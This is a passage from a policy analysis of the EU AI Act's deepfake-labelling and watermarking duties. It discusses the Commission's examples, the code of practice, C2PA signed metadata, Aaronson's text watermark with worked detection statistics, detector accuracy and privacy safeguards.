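The contrast adjustment is the easiest case. The European Commission lists standard changes to colour and contrast among the edits that need no mark, and says that lighting adjustments generally won't turn a picture into a deepfake. However, an extreme change that alters the picture's meaning needs a mark. If a newspaper used AI to darken a photo of a peaceful march until it looked like a riot at night, readers would get a false idea of the event, so the picture could well be a deepfake too.

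The Commission lists face replacement among the changes that require a mark. A realistic swap that puts a politician at an event he never attended is also a deepfake, and a company that publishes it must label it. If the picture is evidently satire, a discreet notice is enough. Using an invented face doesn't avoid the rule, because the Commission takes "existing" persons to include people who could plausibly exist. This reading fits the aim of preventing deception, but it stretches the ordinary meaning of "existing", and a court might not accept it.

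The property photo is the hardest of the three. Schrittwieser used it as an example of a deepfake that needs a label, but none of the Commission's examples of deepfakes covers it. The guidelines mention "room staging" only in a list of tools that don't interact directly with people, which is relevant to chatbot notices, not deepfakes.

The European Commission gives the example of an advertisement showing a real car in front of an AI-generated background, which isn't a deepfake as long as the advertisement doesn't mislead people about the car. In another of its examples, an AI image that makes a product look better than it is in real life can be a deepfake. Furniture in a picture of a flat affects how large a room looks and what seems to fit in it, and it can cover a damp patch on the wall, so it can mislead people about the flat even if an estate agent argues that the flat is the product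 and the sofa is only background.

The Commission also tells deployers to consider everyone likely to see the content, including people with little experience of AI. Some flat-hunters won't know that agents add furniture digitally. Schrittwieser's answer is therefore safer, and the agent could easily add a short notice under the photo.

Content at the far end of the scale may not need a deepfake label. The Commission's example is an AI-generated picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower, which nobody would take for a real event. The provider must still mark it in machine-readable form. The scale is therefore a fair guide to the marking duty but a poor guide to the deepfake label, which depends on what viewers are likely to believe.

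### Mandatory duties with a choice of method

Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh wanted disclosure to be mandatory because, if it is voluntary, bad actors may refuse to label their content or label it misleadingly. But in their own fitness check, they say that malicious people will ignore a mandatory rule too. A better reason for a mandatory rule is that it would get law-abiding businesses to add labels they would otherwise leave off, perhaps because a label spoils a picture or puts customers off.

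Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh praised Article 35(1)(k) of the Digital Services Act, which lets platforms choose the means. This is consistent with their call for mandatory duties, because a law can require a company to tell people that a video is artificial and still let it decide how. They had a good reason to want that freedom, since they expected a rule that prescribed one technique to go out of date quickly.

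The article is a poor example of what they wanted, though. Prominent markings are only one of the measures a platform may take, so the platform can choose whether to label at all, as well as how. Article 50(4) is closer to their position because it requires disclosure without prescribing a particular label.

The Digital Services Act has one advantage over Article 50(4) in that it covers manipulated images whatever tool someone used to make them, so a platform could also label a picture doctored by hand. That would help with some of the human-made images that people believed more readily in the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, but not with a genuine photograph under a false caption.

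Freedom of method also has the drawback that labels differ from one platform to the next. Höltervennhoff and colleagues report that in March 2025 YouTube put its label for most altered videos in the expanded description, where viewers have to look for it, and X had no uniform label. Meta had changed "Made with AI" to the vaguer "AI info" after complaints from people who thought it had wrongly flagged their pictures. Focus group participants wanted consistent rules across platforms and countries.

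The code of practice offers a compromise. According to Orrick, signatories can use a common EU icon built around the letters "AI" or an equivalent label of their own, and they must begin audio deepfakes with a short spoken disclaimer. Companies that don't sign the code can use another method if it meets Article 50's requirements. If enough companies adopt the icon, people will have one symbol to learn.

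Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh also wanted platforms to share responsibility for the content they distribute. The AI Act doesn't go that far. The European Commission can only "strongly" encourage a platform that hosts someone else's deepfake to keep the label in place. So if an estate agent labels a photo correctly, the AI Act doesn't guarantee that the label will still be on the photo when a flat-hunter sees it.

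## Machine-readable marks and the tools that detect them

When a platform drops a visible label, software may still find a mark inside the file. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh rated such marks only "fair" but wanted regulators to prioritize them over visible labels.

### Four ways to mark a file

The 2024 report describes four marking techniques. Metadata marking adds a note to the part of a file that holds details such as the date and camera settings. Frequency marking splits a picture or recording into components, from broad patterns to fine detail, and alters some of them too slightly for people to notice. Statistical marking leaves a pattern in the pixel values or word choices. Cryptographic marking, as the report describes it, uses a secret key to lock a mark into the content.

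The cryptographic category mixes embedded watermarks with signed metadata. Two of its examples, Google's SynthID and Meta's AudioSeal, are watermarks that change the pixels or the sound itself. The third, C2PA, is an industry standard for recording where a file came from. It consists mainly of signed metadata, although a provider can combine it with a watermark.

*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (Fritz, 2026), a study for the European Commission, explains how the signing works. The software computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture. It stores the hash with a statement of the picture's origin and signs both with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that neither has changed.

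A C2PA signature is very hard to forge, but the metadata is easy to lose. Many image hosts strip out large blocks of metadata to save space, and C2PA metadata often takes up more than 10 kilobytes. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh's description of cryptographic marks as "extremely difficult to remove or forge" is therefore right about forging C2PA marks but wrong about removing them. A valid signature can also accompany a false claim because, as Fritz points out, the standard doesn't require anyone to verify the information.

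| Type of mark | Where it is | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain metadata | File details | Cheap and easy to read | Easy to remove or falsify |
| Signed metadata (C2PA) | File details | Reveals tampering | Easy to remove |
| Embedded watermark (SynthID for images, frequency methods) | Pixels or sound | Stays when the metadata is lost | Needs the right detector |
| Statistical text watermark | Choice of words | Survives copying and pasting | Needs a fairly long, varied text |

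### How a text watermark works

Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh illustrate statistical marking with a scheme that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was developing at OpenAI. Their summary matches Aaronson's 2022 talk, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, which only outlines the scheme. He stated the full rule on the podcast AXRP in 2023.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each candidate a probability, p, and the software normally draws one at random. Under Aaronson's scheme, a secret function also gives each candidate a number, r, between 0 and 1, based on the candidate and the few tokens before it. The software then picks the candidate with the largest r^(1/p).

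Suppose the model is describing a winter morning and has two candidates for the next word. "Cold" has a probability of 0.8 and happens to get an r of 0.6, while "bitter" has a probability of 0.2 and gets an r of 0.9. "Cold" scores 0.6^1.25, or 0.53, and "bitter" scores 0.9^5, or 0.59, so the software writes "bitter".

The exponent keeps unlikely words from being chosen often. Across all possible values of r, "bitter" would be chosen exactly one time in five, which is the probability the model gave it. To a reader without the key, the choices look random and the writing is no worse.

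To check a text, the detector recalculates r for each token and adds up the values of ln(1/(1−r)). It needs the key, but not the prompt or the model's probabilities. "Bitter" adds 2.30 to the total, whereas "cold" would have added only 0.92. In unmarked text, r is effectively random, so each token adds 1 on average.

*Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the exact distribution of this total, assuming that the values of r in unmarked text are independent. The total for 200 unmarked tokens averages 200, with a standard deviation of about 14. About one in 20,000 unmarked texts of this length would reach 260 or more by chance, so a total that high is strong evidence of a mark. A marked text of the same length would average about 275 if every token were a choice like the one between "cold" and "bitter". A repeated phrase gets the same values of r each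 time, so a detector should count it only once.

The scheme works only where the model has a real choice. If one candidate is almost certain, it is chosen whatever its r, and the token adds no more to the total than it would in unmarked text. Aaronson's example is a list of prime numbers, which can hardly be marked at all. He proved that if the average entropy (how uncertain the model is about the next token) is halved, the detector needs about four times as many tokens. With OpenAI's prototype, a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough. *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (2026) proposes a more efficient test for the same scheme, which should allow detectors to work with shorter texts.

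OpenAI never deployed its text watermark. According to Aaronson's *Theory and AI Alignment*, the company worried, among other things, that customers would dislike watermarking and move to a competitor. This supports the 2024 report's argument for a mandatory rule, since a rule that binds every provider removes much of that worry. Google deployed a very similar method for text as part of SynthID. The SynthID name covers both an image watermark and a statistical text watermark, which is another reason not to classify it as "cryptographic".

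### Why the rating was only "fair"

Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh had two main reservations about machine-readable marks. One was that focusing on technology can distract from wider problems, such as targeted political advertising. The other, which mattered more to the rating, was that marks depend on reliable and unbiased detectors, which are often missing.

Their main example of a poor detector is a classifier that OpenAI launched in January 2023 and withdrew later that year because of low accuracy. In OpenAI's own test on a "challenge set" of English texts, the classifier caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones.

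Suppose a university uses the classifier to check 1,000 essays, 100 of which AI wrote. At these rates, it would flag 26 of the AI-written essays and 81 of the 900 that students wrote. Only 26 of the 107 flags, or about 24%, would be correct, and it would miss 74 AI-written essays. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh also cite research in which such tools were more likely to flag the work of non-native English speakers.

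OpenAI's tool was a classifier, which estimates from a text's style whether a machine wrote it, rather than looking for a watermark. Aaronson told AXRP that such tools had attributed parts of the Bible to a machine. He also expected any given classifier to get worse as language models became better at imitating people.

A watermark detector looks for a deliberately added signal, so its operator can choose the rate of false alarms in advance. *Watermarkable Multi-Draft Speculative Sampling via Poisson Processes* (2026) tested Aaronson's score on unmarked text with a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms, and the actual rate was close. At the much stricter threshold of 260, a detector would probably flag none of the university's 900 human-written essays if each were 200 tokens long. There is also no obvious reason it would flag non-native speakers' essays more often, because the secret numbers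 are unrelated to writing style.

The 2024 report treats classifiers and watermark detectors as one problem, but its evidence against classifiers is of little use for judging watermark detectors. It also cites a paper on voice cloning to claim that current watermarking schemes "are not designed for detection". This is wrong as a general statement, because Aaronson designed his scheme so that people could detect AI-written text.

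Watermark detectors also find only the marks they were built for, so a negative result doesn't show that a person wrote the text. The writer may have used a model that adds no mark, or rewritten the text enough to remove it. People may also lack access to the detector. In late 2025, Aaronson complained that Google had been "stingy" with access to its text detector, which was therefore of little use to colleagues who suspected students of cheating. This is a better justification for the "fair" rating than the failure of OpenAI's classifier.

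### Marking at the point of generation

Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh wanted whoever generates the content to be mainly responsible for marking it. Article 50(2) comes close by placing the duty on the provider of the AI system. However, the provider of an image app often didn't develop the model inside it, and the Act doesn't require the model's developer to add a mark.

An audit of 50 popular image generators showed how marks can get lost between marking and detection. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) created at least two images with each system, using one prompt for a PhD student and another for a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then inspected the metadata, ran the publicly available watermark detectors and read the providers' documentation.

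The researchers found machine-readable marks in 19 of the 50 systems (38%), and five of those marked only some images. Eight of the ten companies that ran their own models in their own products used marks, but only three of the 15 apps that offered other developers' models under their own brand did. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs had an open-source watermark for their models, but the researchers couldn't find it in many of the systems built on them. Nine systems added a visible label, and five of those let users remove it.

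The audit came out more than a year before the marking duty began, so it measures what companies did voluntarily. It may also have missed watermarks for which no public detector existed. Even so, it supports the report's claim that voluntary marking isn't enough.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, opposes mandatory watermarking. It argues that people who want to deceive others can remove marks or use tools that don't add them, which Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh accept. It also argues that governments should tackle specific harms directly. The EU's ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images is an example of this approach.

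The argument is strongest against relying on marks alone. A mark can still help a newsroom identify a synthetic picture that someone shared without meaning to deceive. Such pictures often come from mainstream tools whose providers will obey the law. But requiring marks, like requiring visible labels, could make unmarked fakes more convincing.

### What the code requires of marks

Article 50(2) names four qualities that marking solutions must have, but most of the practical detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted. About 190 companies and organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026, according to the Commission.

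For images, audio, video and text in formats such as PDF, signatories must normally use both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Fritz had compared the main techniques for images and video and found that none was a complete solution in every context. Using both makes sense because signed metadata is hard to forge, while a watermark can remain after the metadata is lost. In the 2025 audit, only Google's Gemini had both, so nearly every generator would have had to change to meet the code.

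The code requires only a watermark for plain text, which can't carry metadata, and only when the text is longer than 200 tokens. This cut-off is reasonable but imperfect. Under Aaronson's scheme, a watermark can be detected with confidence in a varied passage of that length, but a list of prime numbers would still carry almost no signal.

The Commission's guidelines are less prescriptive. Orrick explains that they let providers use one technique or several, as long as the result meets the Act's four requirements. A company that relies on one technique may struggle to show that it meets them. Paul, Weiss notes that the Commission hasn't identified any one technique that currently meets the standard, and that companies outside the code must justify their own measures to the authorities.

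The code also encourages model developers to build watermarks into their models, which would help with the gap the audit found. But this is voluntary, and the provider of the finished app remains responsible. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh's idea of marking at the source would be easier to put into practice if the duty also covered model developers.

### Who can use the detectors, and who tests them

Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh asked for detectors that are widely available, unbiased and standardised around the world. The guidelines require providers to offer a means of detection with results that people can understand. Under the code, the detector must be free, although small providers may charge for heavy use, and it must be open to the public if the public may see the content.

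Plain text is an exception. Because text watermarks are less reliable, providers may restrict the detector to verified experts until better methods exist. These experts include educational organisations, so Aaronson's colleagues should be able to access the text detectors of companies that sign the code, but a parent or newspaper reader might not be able to.

A free detector is also of limited use to someone who doesn't know which company's detector to try. Signatories must therefore make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They could build a common system that sends a picture to the right detector, mark the content with a public signpost that names the detector, or run a shared detector. According to the European Commission's code, suitable standards exist so far only for signed metadata, so the global standard that the 2024 report called for is still some way off.

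On bias, the code requires signatories to demonstrate low error rates on varied content, but it sets no maximum rate and doesn't mention writers' backgrounds. These omissions matter less for watermark detectors than for classifiers. The code makes forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI generation in unmarked content, optional because the technology isn't mature enough. Making it optional is consistent with the report's criticism of OpenAI's classifier.

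In their report, under the heading "slow AI", Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh suggested that companies should test labelling and detection systems before launching a product. Article 50(2) doesn't mention such tests, but the code requires them before release and regularly afterwards, under realistic conditions. The tests must cover ordinary changes, such as compression and cropping, as well as deliberate attempts to remove or fake a mark.

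Companies may use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist, and they don't have to involve outside experts. A company could therefore choose a test that its own watermark is likely to pass. Regulators can ask for the documentation and access to the system, but they will find it hard to compare companies that have measured different things.

Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh were more cautious about open-source watermarking and recommended only exploring whether it was feasible. The audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues is an example of its benefits. The open-source software included a public detector, which they used to find watermarks in six systems whose providers hadn't disclosed them.

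Letting anyone check for a mark can make it less secure, however. If OpenAI had published the key to Aaronson's scheme, anyone could have checked a text without the company's help, but they could also have used the key to check whether they had removed a mark, or to put OpenAI's mark on text its model never wrote. In 2023, Aaronson told AXRP that he didn't know how to build a scheme with a public key for checking and a private one for marking. The code lets providers choose whether to publish a specification, offer downloadable software or run the detector as an online service.

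### Marks without surveillance

Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh also warned that marks could be used to monitor the people who create content. A file that records every editing step in Photoshop can reveal a lot about how a designer works, and it could expose political activists who need to work confidentially. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh wanted lawmakers to stop technology companies from tracking people excessively in the name of transparency.

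The mark required by Article 50(2) only has to show that content is artificial. Fritz notes that the Act doesn't require any data about the creator. The code encourages providers to add the name of the AI system, the company and the time of generation, but tells them to leave out privacy-sensitive information unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it. For edited content, it encourages them to record the type of edit and recommends combining several AI edits into one marker. This is much less than a full editing history. However, a company with detailed account records might still be able to use the time of generation to work out who made a picture.

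Providers may also keep logs of what their systems produce, so they can later check whether a text or picture came from one of those systems. Aaronson saw a privacy risk, because even answering such a query could reveal how other people had used the system. The code makes logging optional, limits it to outputs and gives users control over what the provider stores and for how long.

The person who checks a file also needs protection. If a journalist uploads a confidential photograph to check whether it is genuine, the provider could learn what the journalist is investigating. The code therefore requires providers to delete uploaded content immediately after the check and keep no copy.
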